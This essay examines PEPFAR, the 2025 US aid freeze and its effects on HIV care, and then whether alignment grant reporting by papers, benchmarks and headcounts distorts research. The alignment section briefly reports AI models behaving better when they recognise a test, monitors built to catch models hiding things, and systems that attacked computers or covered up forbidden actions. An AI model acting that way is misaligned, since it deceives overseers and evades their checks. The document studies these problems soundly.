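President Bush asked Congress in 2003 for $15 billion over five years to prevent 7 million HIV infections, treat at least 2 million people and care for millions more. Congress set much of the design of the programme, PEPFAR, by law. PEPFAR had to spend 55 per cent of its money on treatment, and three-quarters of that on antiretroviral drugs, which patients must take for life to control the virus. Another 20 per cent went on prevention, a third of it for programmes that encouraged abstinence.

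The programme's first director, Randall Tobias, ran it from Washington and made it much the same in every country. Natsios compares it to an industrial assembly line. Contractors and charities did much of the work, largely bypassing health ministries. Some put up tents and began treating patients almost as soon as the money arrived. In Nigeria, Harvard University oversaw care at ten hospitals and ran its own drug distribution network, according to Harvard Magazine's *The politics of paying for HIV care* (2010).

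South Africa was different because its government would not let the Americans pay for antiretroviral drugs and told them to focus on training and capacity building. Natsios says it was the only country where PEPFAR spent much on institutions in its first five years. His claim may be slightly unfair, since Harvard's staff in Botswana were advising the health ministry and training health workers.

Natsios later decided that PEPFAR was a disaster relief programme, and a great success by that standard. But disaster relief ends when people can look after themselves again, and HIV has no cure. He quotes Laurie Garrett's 2007 warning that the charity would one day ease off in every country and leave little behind where nobody had built local institutions. He thought the same of the malaria initiative, which he had agreed to run on PEPFAR's model. PEPFAR is the better test because it was much larger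 and collected figures from individual clinics every quarter.

### What PEPFAR had built by 2024

By 2024 PEPFAR was supporting treatment for about 20 million people. It has saved more than 26 million lives since 2003, according to amfAR's *Measuring the Global Impact of PEPFAR Disruptions* (2026), though any such figure depends on an estimate of how many people would have died without the programme.

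The evidence on health systems is better than Natsios might have expected. *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze* (Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis which found that government health spending and the health workforce grew nearly twice as fast in PEPFAR countries as in others from 2010 to 2023. amfAR, an AIDS research charity that wants this funding to continue, did the analysis, and PEPFAR did not choose its countries at random, so we can't conclude that PEPFAR caused the growth. But the growth is hard to reconcile with the fear that PEPFAR was weakening local health services.

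Treatment had also moved into ordinary clinics. In Mozambique, 97 per cent of health facilities offered antiretroviral drugs, and about 2.1 million of the 2.4 million people with HIV were taking them. Yet the United States was paying roughly 93 per cent of the country's HIV costs, according to *The impact of the U.S. funding interruption on HIV services* (Moiana Uetela, Tiberi and colleagues, 2025). When Natsios calls a programme unsustainable, he usually means that no local institution could run it. Mozambique's clinics could deliver the drugs, but the country lacked the money for them.

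The Bush Center's *PEPFAR and communities* presents PEPFAR as a model of local ownership. This seems overstated, because the programme was still supporting about 260,000 health workers in 2024, judging by the staffing figures Honermann and colleagues report.

### What Washington stopped and what it restored

On 20 January 2025 President Trump paused foreign development aid for 90 days, and four days later his administration ordered aid programmes to stop work. A waiver soon let some HIV treatment and testing restart, along with work to stop mothers passing the virus to their babies. It did not cover male circumcision, most programmes for high-risk groups such as sex workers, or most pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), drugs taken to avoid infection.

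USAID and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, ran most of PEPFAR. A court order allowed CDC-funded programmes to resume in mid-February, according to *Effects of Stop-Work orders on HIV testing, treatment and programmes for prevention* (Saito, Farahani and colleagues, 2025). Most of USAID's HIV programmes, however, received termination notices, and USAID then closed.

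The government did not publish a list of what it had ended. Analysts working from leaked lists estimated that it had cancelled 71 per cent of USAID's HIV awards, but that these accounted for only about 24 per cent of PEPFAR's planned money. The 2025 cuts therefore test what happens when a donor suddenly withdraws perhaps a quarter of the funding and mostly spares treatment, which is less than what Natsios was worried about.

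The State Department now runs what remains, under the America First Global Health Strategy. According to Brookings' *The new America First Global Health Strategy could erode years of progress*, the strategy has given countries more ownership of their programmes but also makes aid depend on geopolitical bargains. Natsios had wanted more country ownership for years, though presumably not in this way.

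### What happened to patients

PEPFAR's own figures are the best evidence, but they are easy to misread. The official release of April 2026 covered only July to September 2025, because the government said it had less confidence in the earlier quarters. An accidental release in January 2026 had included the whole year and appeared to show that the number of people on treatment fell by 3.5 million in the first three months of 2025.

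Honermann and colleagues found that most of this fall came from clinics that had stopped reporting. PEPFAR's data do not distinguish between a clinic that treated nobody and one that did not report. At the clinics that reported in every quarter, the number of people on treatment fell by about 350,000, or 2.3 per cent, but by September it was slightly higher than before the freeze.

The table compares the year to September 2025 with the year before. For people on treatment, it compares the last quarter of each year.

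| | Change at all sites | Change at clinics that reported every quarter |
|---|---|---|
| People on treatment | −1% | +0.3% |
| HIV tests | −18% | −6% |
| New diagnoses | −25% | −13% |
| People starting treatment | −24% | −16% |
| People starting PrEP | −33% | −27% |

Missing reports exaggerate some of the falls in the first column. The second column leaves out testing by outreach workers, which fell by 42 per cent.

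Treatment held up partly because governments prioritised it and reassigned staff, and partly because patients already had pills at home. Just before the freeze, half of PEPFAR's patients had received six months' supply at their last visit, and another 36 per cent three to five months'. The number of people on treatment, PEPFAR's best-known figure, is therefore slow to show damage. If clinics find fewer new cases this year, fewer people will be on treatment in later years.

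A simple count of people on treatment can also fail to show when patients take fewer pills than they should. When Juma Bwanika heard on the radio in Uganda that HIV services would shut for 90 days, he cut back from one pill a day to one every three days, according to Devex's *One year after US aid freeze*. He was still taking antiretroviral drugs, so the count would still include him.

Worldwide figures, which include people PEPFAR never supported, show a similar pattern. UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, reports in *United to end AIDS* (2026) that 32.1 million people were receiving treatment in December 2025, 3 per cent more than a year earlier. Growth had previously averaged 4 per cent. International funding for HIV fell by 18 per cent in 2025, but total funding fell by only 6 per cent because many governments in poorer countries spent more of their own money.

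Some prevention work has begun to grow again. By October 2026, 175,000 people in nine African countries had received lenacapavir, a new twice-yearly injection to prevent HIV, according to UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026). The total in June was about 51,000.

### Deaths in the models and deaths in the estimates

One modelling study that Honermann and colleagues cite estimated that a 90-day freeze would cause 60,000 to 74,000 extra deaths in seven African countries. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* (Brazier, Duda and colleagues, 2026) cites models that attribute more than 120,000 deaths by November 2025 to the disruption. Some much larger forecasts, of up to 4.1 million extra deaths by 2030, assumed that PEPFAR would end completely or almost completely.

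These figures are modelled estimates of the deaths the cuts would cause, not counts of individual deaths. UNAIDS's *Global AIDS Brief* (2026) estimates that AIDS killed 570,000 people in 2025, down from 600,000 in 2024. This fall does not prove the models wrong, because deaths had been falling for years and might have fallen further without the freeze. The UNAIDS estimate for 2025 also ranges from 440,000 to 740,000, so all the deaths in the smaller forecasts could fall within its margin of error.

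Honermann and colleagues think many early models overestimated the loss of treatment because they did not fully allow for how governments, clinics and patients would adapt. They still expect more infections and deaths if testing and prevention do not recover. Some people have certainly lost treatment, so the steady total does not show that the freeze did no harm.

### Which countries coped

If Natsios was right, countries that ran and paid for their own services should have coped best. South Africa is the best case for this. According to the Center for Global Development, cancelled awards made up more than 75 per cent of the PEPFAR money planned for the country, against 25 to 50 per cent in Malawi, Uganda, Tanzania and several others. But *The Fragility of Aid*, in The Politic, reports that PEPFAR had provided only 18 per cent of South Africa's HIV budget in 2022. *Impact of PEPFAR Funding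 Cuts on HIV Programme Performance and Outcomes* (Luke and Konah, 2026) reports that the country lost more than 8,000 PEPFAR-supported health workers.

Treatment in South Africa does not seem to have collapsed. The country had three-fifths of the clinics with gaps in their reports, and across that whole group the number of people on treatment fell by 6 per cent over the year. A funding loss on the same scale in Mozambique would have removed most of the national HIV budget.

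In Nigeria, by contrast, PEPFAR had paid for 99.9 per cent of the country's budget for HIV prevention drugs, according to The Independent. The number of people receiving PrEP later fell by more than half in Nigeria, Cameroon and Zambia, according to The Financial Express' *World risks HIV resurgence as funding falls*.

The first weeks of the freeze fit Natsios's theory less well. Saito and colleagues followed 165 CDC-funded clinics in four countries until the end of March 2025. The clinics were a convenience sample, so they may not be typical. Weekly HIV tests fell by 35 per cent in Zambia and 33 per cent in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where a rebel advance also closed services. In Angola testing dipped and then recovered. In South Sudan it barely changed, although the country's institutions are widely considered weak. South Sudan's clinics, unlike the others, did not rely on USAID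 programmes to send them patients. They had also stocked up on supplies in case an election led to unrest. Supplies and independence from USAID seem to have mattered more at first than the strength of the local health ministry.

The experience of local charities fits Natsios's argument even less well. Groups led by people with HIV, or by others at high risk, are local institutions in the ordinary sense, but in 12 countries that UNAIDS examined, 99.4 per cent of their money came from abroad. In a 2026 survey of 79 such groups, the support they gave people living with HIV had fallen by half. Garrett had seen the problem with relying on foreign money in 2007, when she urged donors to help build local industries and other sources of income as well as health services.

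PEPFAR's treatment programme has not collapsed, but Washington also kept paying for most of it. Services shrank quickly where the money stopped. PEPFAR's spending on condoms and lubricants, for example, fell by 93 per cent. This is consistent with what Natsios predicted, but under almost any theory of aid, a free service would shrink when nobody pays for it.

Evidence for his theory in particular would have to show that institution-building programmes survived the same cuts better. The closure of USAID makes this very hard to show, because the agency's work with courts, ministries and research centres ended too. It is also too early to judge, since the court project's case-tracking system might still be running a year after the donor left and be out of use after five. PEPFAR's clinics sent in figures every quarter, so their losses became visible within a year, while nobody routinely counts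 how many trained judges still use what they learned.

### First for reporting, and still under attack

The other prediction was that good results would protect aid politically. Brian Atwood's indicators had already provided a test of this at USAID, which came first in George Mason University's 1999 ranking of federal agencies.

The researchers were grading performance reports, not the aid itself, so a sceptic could accept the ranking and still think the money wasted. Senator Jesse Helms, who had once described foreign aid as throwing money down a "foreign rat hole", was calling for USAID's closure again in January 2001. Natsios credits Hillary Clinton, then First Lady, with saving the agency from an earlier attempt to merge it into the State Department, so her support seems to have protected it more than the indicators did.

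PEPFAR is a better argument for countable results. Politicians of both parties praised it for two decades, and even Natsios thought its headline figure, the number of people on treatment, was what politicians needed. He wanted aid agencies to produce more such simple figures for the public, and to use different, more detailed evidence to run their programmes.

PEPFAR's reputation did not prevent the freeze, but it may have helped afterwards. The waiver exempted treatment, and in July 2025 the Senate refused to cancel $400 million for PEPFAR while agreeing to cancel nearly $8 billion of other foreign aid. This is the best evidence that visible results protect a budget, though many churches and a former Republican president also supported PEPFAR. Being easy to count was clearly not enough, since the waiver left out condoms and circumcisions, which are as easy to count as pills.

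### Why the United States and Britain cut aid

In the executive order that began the aid freeze, the Trump administration called for a review of whether programmes were efficient and consistent with US foreign policy, and complained that the aid bureaucracy was out of line with American interests and values. Officials also said they were attacking "waste, fraud, and abuse", according to African Mission Healthcare's *Oh, Doctor, I Don't Know What I'll Do*. Herbert Beckington, USAID's inspector general, had used almost the same words to the Senate in 1992, before the agency had most of its indicators.

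PEPFAR had plenty of figures that could in principle have countered the charge of inefficiency, but the administration stopped the work before reviewing the programmes. Figures are even less useful against the complaint about American interests, because a politician who thinks that treating Ugandans is not America's job will not change his mind on learning how many have been treated.

Britain cut aid for a different reason again. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, told Parliament in February 2025 that aid would fall from 0.5 to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for more defence spending. He did not argue that aid had failed. An earlier government had cut aid from 0.7 to 0.5 per cent in 2021, blaming the cost of the pandemic. Few donors had worked harder than Britain at counting results, but this did not prevent either cut.

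Defenders of the results agenda can point to the years before that. British aid rose to 0.7 per cent of national income in 2013, while the government was cutting many other budgets and DFID was publicising its target of 11 million schoolchildren. Such figures may have helped ministers to defend the increase, but all three main parties had promised it before the 2010 election, which was before DFID announced its targets.

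### Can information change voters' minds?

Survey experiments are a more direct way to find out whether information wins support. Researchers give randomly chosen people different facts about aid, then ask them all whether the government should cut it. In 2017 Thomas Scotto and three colleagues published one such experiment, conducted in the United States and Britain. People who learned what percentage of the national budget went to aid were less likely to want cuts, though many still did.

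This is encouraging for anyone who wants to defend aid with facts, but the fact that raised support was how little aid costs. People may not respond the same way to the number of children in school. To test the results agenda's political claim, researchers would need to give one group a total like that, another the findings of a good evaluation, and a third nothing, then ask all three about their support for aid straight away and again some months later. Even a lasting effect might not protect the budget, because a government looking for money for its army can cut a programme that most voters mildly approve of.

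## Papers, benchmarks and headcounts in alignment grant reporting

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may become more capable than the people who check them. Many of these researchers work for AI companies, while governments and philanthropic funders make grants to universities, non-profit organisations and individuals.

Any real benefit from an alignment grant, like that of the court project, may be years away and hard to trace to a single grant, but a grantee can produce papers, benchmark scores and newly trained researchers fairly soon. Natsios and Eyben would expect funders to demand these outputs and grantees to choose work that produces them. The prediction about funders looks mostly wrong so far, because the main alignment funders seem to ask for much less reporting than aid agencies do.

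### What funders ask for

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is one of the field's largest philanthropic funders. It originally expected to review every grant in depth and publish the results. Davis (2018) explained in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* why it gave this up. Open Philanthropy practised "hits-based giving", backing many long shots and expecting a few big successes to make up for the failures. If a grant with a 50 per cent chance of working fails, the failure is little evidence that the decision to fund it was bad.

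Staff instead telephoned each grantee about every six months and sorted what they learned into updates, lessons and impact. A new paper or employee counted as an "update", meaning news that raised or lowered their expectations for the grant. They reserved "impact" for major milestones that had probably made the world better. Davis wrote this about all of Open Philanthropy's grants, and Coefficient Giving now warns that the article may be out of date, but a later Open Philanthropy guide describes much the same system. In that guide, informal check-ins replace formal reports for most grants, though the bodies that pay out the money occasionally need more for legal reasons.

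Applying was also fairly quick. Applicants to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), which offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research, first sent a 300-word expression of interest. Promising applicants then sent a research plan, a timeline and a budget.

The Alignment Project, a fund that the British government's AI Security Institute launched with other backers in 2025, is closer to an aid programme. Applicants in its first round listed up to five earlier outputs, such as papers, patents or products, and described their deliverables and timeline in no more than 500 words. Reviewers looked for "clear, tangible outputs". The fund pays grantees monthly in arrears if they report on their milestones, and at the end its staff check whether they achieved all the agreed outcomes.

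A DFID contractor would recognise this, but the fund does not set a quota of papers or a target score on a benchmark. Shortlisted applicants also spent four weeks improving their proposals with an assigned research sponsor, which gave them more say in the plan than Eyben had over her logframe. Much depends on how the sponsor treats unexpected results. A mathematician who discovers in the third month that the planned theorem is false has learned something valuable but may also have missed a milestone. The Alignment Project is a substantial funder, having awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round.

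The Long-Term Future Fund was at the other extreme. It made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026, according to EA Funds, which ran it. That is roughly $42,000 per grant, too little to justify much paperwork. The web page for its successor, EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, lists grant sizes and aims but no reporting terms. Tom Barnes wrote that a sister fund asked grantees for a short form after six months and had no process for evaluating grants afterwards. *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (abergal and Jonas_, 2021) announced that grantees can decline a public write-up, so the public sees even less.

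Yet such counts are common. MATS, a grant-funded fellowship that trains alignment researchers, told applicants for its summer 2026 programme that its 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations. It reported an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of the papers had at least 37 citations each, and said that about 80 per cent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. These figures come from an advertisement, so they don't show that a funder demanded them. Academics counted citations long before anyone funded alignment, and an organisation competing for applicants and donors has its own reasons to publish impressive totals.

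If counts distort alignment research, they probably do so mainly through applications for funding or jobs, and much less through the reports people write afterwards.

### What a paper shows

Suppose a funder gives two researchers $400,000 over two years to build a monitor that reads an AI model's internal activity and flags when the model is hiding something from its users. After a year they publish a paper. Other researchers can check the method and build on it, and the funder knows that the pair can finish a piece of work.

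The funder does not know whether the monitor works on the models companies are using by then, or whether any company wants it. A count of papers also leaves out useful failures. If the researchers discover that their monitor reacts mainly to the word "secret", reporting this could save other teams months of work, but a conference is less likely to accept that paper than one about a monitor that works.

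Publication counts are harder to interpret when cohorts have had different amounts of time to publish. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, one cohort had had about two years since the programme, and 26 of the 42 fellows tracked had published something, with an average of 33 citations per fellow. A much more recent cohort had had about six months, and 12 of 87 fellows had published, with an average of 2.2 citations. A funder who compared these figures without the dates would conclude that the programme was in sharp decline.

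The same analysis gives reason to doubt that the programme deserves credit for all the papers. In the two most recent cohorts, the best single predictor of whether fellows would publish was how reviewers had rated their publication record when they applied. We would expect this if MATS is good at choosing people who would have published anyway. MATS may also have helped them write better papers, but a count of papers doesn't measure their quality.

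Citations measure whether other researchers noticed a paper, and they can pile up before anyone knows whether the method is useful. In 2025 Open Philanthropy described sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can label, as the most widely studied way of finding what a model represents. It also wrote that researchers had found few cases in which interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, did better than methods based only on the model's behaviour. Many papers on sparse autoencoders could therefore cite one another without making any AI system safer. The papers may still have value, since some basic research only becomes useful after a long time.

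Adoption by a developer is better evidence than citations. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its own systems, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. If Anthropic or another company ran the invented monitor, the funder would learn more from that than from 50 citations.

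But adoption is also a biased measure. A company will be quicker to adopt a monitor that is cheap and rarely interrupts customers than one that catches more problems but costs twice as much to run. Nobody can yet adopt research on systems that don't exist. Companies may also keep their security measures secret, even from the researcher who invented them.

AI is also making the paper count less informative every year. When a paper took two people six months, a funder who received four at the end of a two-year grant knew roughly how much work they represented. AI systems can now do much of the coding and drafting. If they cut the time to one month, the same pair could submit 24 papers, and the funder would have to read them to find out whether they contained more than the four would have. Reading takes longer than counting, so a busy funder will be tempted to rely on the count anyway.

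### What a benchmark score shows

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for scoring AI models or methods. Researchers need benchmarks because without them they can each test their own method on the examples that suit it best. Open Philanthropy listed better benchmarks for interpretability among the 21 areas it wanted to fund in 2025. So a funder who asks for scores is asking for something that good researchers often produce anyway.

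The best-known warning about safety scores, *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024), is now mainly of historical interest. The paper statistically combined many language models' results on tests of general ability into one capability score per model, then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. The match was close for many benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, on which more capable models did better. Resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) did not follow capability in the same way.

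A model that makes fewer false statements may well be safer. The problem is attribution, as it was with Britain's 11 million schoolchildren. If scores on a safety test rise whenever companies build bigger models, a grantee can report a large improvement that would have happened without the grant. The models in the study are long out of date and the correlations may have changed, but anyone can repeat the check on newer models.

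In a broader review, *Measuring What Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found basic weaknesses in how researchers build them. Many were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning or safety, but lacked a clear or agreed definition of it. Only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models, so readers usually could not tell whether a two-point lead was more than luck. Some of these weaknesses would be fairly easy to fix.

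Safety tests also have a problem that arithmetic tests do not. AI models often recognise that they are in an alignment test and may behave better than they otherwise would. Some newer work tries to correct for this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Anthropic researchers altered the internal activity of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to counter its awareness of being tested.

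A monitor can also score well on a benchmark and fail in practice. Suppose the invented monitor catches 95 per cent of the dishonest conversations in a benchmark and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the honest ones. If half the test conversations are dishonest, this looks excellent. A company then runs the monitor on a million real conversations, of which ten are dishonest. It will probably catch nine or ten of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Unless the staff who read the alarms have a quick way to sort them, they will give up long before they find the real cases. The score was accurate, but the funder also needed to know how rare dishonest conversations are in real use and what the company would do with an alarm.

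### Counting people

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the field at about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 of them in technical research. Estimates for single topics are very rough. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time workers take neural networks apart to see how they function, and Shallow Review's *Other interpretability* adds another 30 to 60. These ranges are so wide that nobody could use them to prove that the number of people on a topic had grown by half in a year.

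Headcounts are useful to a funder because a field with 30 people can't pursue many ideas at once and has few people to train the next hundred. But people may no longer be the scarcest resource. EA Funds argues that the field has plenty of fellowships and courses but too few organisations that can employ the people who finish them. If that is right, a training programme could report more graduates every year while the number of useful jobs hardly changed.

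Alumni surveys are the usual way to find out what became of the trainees. In a 2024 MATS survey, 46 per cent of the alumni asked replied, and 78 per cent of those 72 people described their work as alignment research or something close to it. If none of the others worked on alignment, the true share was 36 per cent, and if all of them did, it was 90 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field are probably less willing to answer a survey about it. MATS says its current claim of about 80 per cent covers only alumni who graduated before 2025. This restriction is fair to recent graduates but easy to miss in the shorter advertisement.

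The job categories are also unclear. MATS reports that one respondent who ticked "working/interning on AI capabilities" described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model, so this person was presumably making AI both safer and more powerful. In a 2025 MATS survey, all 18 respondents from one cohort were recorded as working at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced models, and 94 per cent as working at an AI safety organisation. Either the two categories overlap almost completely or the table contains a mistake. MATS treats this survey as an upper bound on its impact, because engaged and successful alumni are more likely to reply.

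The larger question is what these people would have done without the programme. If 96 of 120 fellows go on to work in alignment, but 72 of them would have done so anyway, the programme added 24 people, and each one cost four times as much as the headline figure implies. If some of the 24 took jobs that other good candidates would have filled, it added fewer. The other 72 may still have gained a lot, since many alumni in the 2025 survey credited MATS with better research skills, but that benefit is separate from adding people to the field and needs its own evidence.

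MATS is in a good position to measure how its programme affects careers. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, about 120 received offers, and each research group ranked its own shortlist. Three years later, MATS could compare the careers of the last people to get an offer with those of the first people on the waiting list. A lottery among applicants whom the reviewers rated about equally would give a better comparison. It would also be fairer, because reviewers can't reliably rank such similar applicants.

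### Do researchers prefer problems they can show progress on?

Some critics inside the field think it has drifted towards the wrong problems, much as Natsios thought USAID had drifted towards bed nets. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) that most of his colleagues resemble the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his account, people who attack the hardest parts of alignment usually make no progress, then either leave or switch to an easier problem and persuade themselves that it matters. Over time the field fills up with people working on easier problems, who then train the newcomers.

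This could happen even if funders required no progress reports, because researchers like to make progress and admire others who do. Funders may strengthen the effect, since an applicant with results is easier to support than one with two years of failed attempts.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, made a different argument in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it. Because they are unlikely to release a system while a legible problem remains unsolved, solving it may only bring the release forward. That could make the world less safe if illegible problems remain. Dai therefore wants more people to work on illegible problems or make them legible.

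Dai uses "legible" to mean understandable to decision-makers, which is different from "countable". A problem can be easy to measure and still leave a chief executive unconcerned. But papers and benchmarks can also make a problem legible. A clear demonstration that models behave differently when given signs that nobody is watching, for example, would help a minister understand an obscure worry. A grantee who produced one would have a good score to report and would also have helped with Dai's problem.

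Open Philanthropy's 2025 list of research areas gives the critics some support. Open Philanthropy marked eight of the 21 areas as favourites, and most of these involved experiments on language models. It set a high bar for conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI, for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence and for new, more transparent kinds of model. It also acknowledged that the list was biased towards subjects its evaluators knew. But the high bar may simply reflect how often such proposals are bad. Open Philanthropy called clear reasoning about these risks "extremely challenging", and said elsewhere in the document that it wanted techniques that would still work on systems far beyond human level.

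The main reply to Wentworth is that researchers who get no feedback can be wrong for a very long time. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole models to work directly on problems that matter for safety, using experiments to test its progress. Nanda and colleagues believe this approach has already proved more promising. Earlier in 2025 the same team had tried sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful requests, and found that a much simpler method did better. Without that test, the team might have gone on improving sparse autoencoders for years.

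Wentworth could answer that feedback from today's models applies only to today's models. The simple detector may fail on a system that understands how the detector works, and no experiment in 2025 could have settled whether it will. Whitty and Dercon had much the same argument with Eyben and Roche about whether corruption is like cattle disease. In alignment, though, researchers can test their claims again on a new generation of models within a year or so, sooner than a court reformer could expect to. A researcher who predicts that a method will fail on more capable models can record the prediction and check it when those models arrive.

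Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change over the year to December 2026. It originally aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It now concentrates more on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research on how models think. According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while some less ambitious methods are working. The team also worries that people will soon learn less from a model's written reasoning, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. It also has real cases to investigate, in which AI systems attacked people's computers or tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do.

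Lindsey gives no sign that the team chose an 18-month horizon to satisfy a budget office of the kind Natsios criticizes. The team works inside a company, has no outside grant to report on, and bases its choice on what the models are doing. The company's commercial needs may have influenced the choice, but that is a guess. The change means that fewer people at Anthropic are pursuing the long-term goal, so independent funders have a stronger case for supporting it.

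### How far the comparison with aid holds

Eyben's argument about the power of funders applies fairly well to alignment grants, but more to choosing topics than to writing reports. A researcher who wants a share of $40 million will look at the list of 21 areas before deciding what to propose. People in the field have worried about this for some time. When EA Funds announced changes to its relationship with Open Philanthropy in 2023, one reader welcomed them as a step towards making funding "less unipolar". Many alignment researchers could take a well-paid job at an AI company, an option the women's network in Ramallah lacked. That helps the researcher more than the research topic, because the company has its own priorities.

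The companies are also among the funders. The Alignment Project lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic as backers, alongside governments and charities. The companies know a great deal about which research is useful, but they also have an interest in which problems become public. Aid donors who require recipients to buy the donor country's goods are a rough equivalent, but an aid donor is not normally the main source of the danger its grantees are studying.

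Delay is in one respect a more serious problem for alignment than for aid. The court project may take ten years to earn people's trust, but somebody can eventually ask them whether it has. If alignment research is meant to prevent a catastrophe, the absence of one could mean either that the research worked or that the danger was never real. In advice that Granted AI appears to reproduce, the Long-Term Future Fund told donors that organisations have to rely on proxies such as progress on relevant questions, and that nobody has a robust way of knowing whether success on those proxies improves the long-term future. It suggested that donors who wanted strong feedback should give to global health instead. So Natsios's claim that an indicator collected during a project can't show whether the project achieved its purpose applies to alignment too, perhaps more strongly than to aid.

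His further claim, that the easiest work to measure is the least transformational, carries over less well. It was already too strong in aid. In alignment, nobody yet knows which work will be transformational, so there is no list of great successes to compare with the measurements. A quick experiment that exposes a fatal flaw in a popular method might matter more than a decade of theory, or much less.

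The parallel is weakest on missing feedback from the people affected. A farmer in Asia could tell USAID that its agricultural adviser was useless. Almost everyone is affected by whether AI systems are safe, but very few people could say whether a particular monitor had made them safer. Asking the public which research to fund would therefore not provide the check that Natsios got from his farmers. It could still answer a political question that Eyben would care about, namely whose intentions the systems are supposed to follow. The engineer who has to run the monitor and read its alarms is probably the closest equivalent to the farmer as a check on quality.

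Alignment funding shows little sign of a counter-bureaucracy. USAID had inspectors, auditors, congressional committees and 1,100 standard indicators, while the new Transformative AI Fund is starting with a head, a planned associate and some shared staff. The Long-Term Future Fund, if anything, had too little administration. One of its managers wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it had failed to stay fast and reliable as applications and grants grew massively. Natsios's criticism of oversight bodies therefore mostly doesn't apply to private alignment funding. It may become more relevant if governments fund more of the work, because rules like the Alignment Project's milestones and monthly claims tend to multiply after a scandal.

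Rules can narrow what a small fund supports even when nobody is measuring results. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund's manager describes grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to politics that took a disproportionate amount of time because they carried legal or reputational risks for the parent charity. Over time he found himself shaping what he would consider around what the charity could handle, much as the USAID officer signs one large contract because 20 small ones are too much trouble. Better indicators would not help in either case, because the cause is legal compliance.

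Alignment funders differ most from aid agencies in their technical knowledge. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, Jake Mendel, who makes technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, used to be a research scientist at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models. The Long-Term Future Fund went further and relied largely on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it funded. Natsios wanted technically trained officers to make decisions, and alignment funders already do something similar.

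Relying on expert judgment has drawbacks that he did not dwell on. Experts tend to favour what they know, as Open Philanthropy admitted of its own list. A reader of EA Funds' announcement also pointed out that in such a small field, many grantees will be friends or former colleagues of the grantmakers. Apollo Research's founders include MATS alumni, and MATS now offers fellows a place with Mendel's grantmaking team. None of this is improper, but a researcher whose ideas are unpopular in that circle can't appeal to an indicator, even a crude count, that would be the same for strangers and friends.

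### What a grant report could ask for

The evidence from aid suggests separating the check that money went where it should from the effort to learn whether the funder's judgement was good. A short financial statement can serve as the check. Learning requires grantees to admit failures, which they will do more readily if their next payment does not depend on what they report.

For the second job, a funder could replace counts with a few questions that take an hour or two to answer. For the invented monitor, they might be these:

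- What did you expect to find, how confident were you, and what did you find?
- What result would have made you abandon this approach, and did you look for it?
- Who outside your team has tried to reproduce or use the monitor, and what went wrong when they did?
- What would you have worked on without this grant?
- What do you now think other people should stop doing?

The first question is useful only if the researchers wrote down their expectations before they began. Davis describes a similar practice on the funder's side, where staff considering a renewal scored the predictions they had made when they approved the original grant. Adding the grantee's own predictions would take little extra work. After 50 grants, a funder could see which researchers and which of its own staff predicted well, even if most of the projects had failed. Grantees might predict only safe things, so the funder should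 reward good calibration on hard questions rather than correct answers to easy ones.

People can answer the other questions dishonestly, just as Eyben invented a number for her logframe. The funder therefore needs a separate check, which it can afford if it checks only a sample of projects. The Alignment Project could choose six of its 60 or so projects at random, two years after they end, and pay outside specialists to find out what became of them. To test the monitor, the specialists might train a model to hide something, give the monitor to a team that doesn't know what is hidden, and see whether it helps the team find out. They should also speak to an engineer who decided not to use the monitor.

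Theoretical work is harder to check in this way, because there may be nothing to run. A funder will have to ask two or three researchers who disagree with the grantee's approach to read the work and say whether they learned anything from it. This is slow and somewhat embarrassing for everyone, and the critics may be wrong. But a critic's admission that they learned something is better evidence than a citation from a sympathetic researcher, and the reading takes a few days, while the grant may have funded two years of research.
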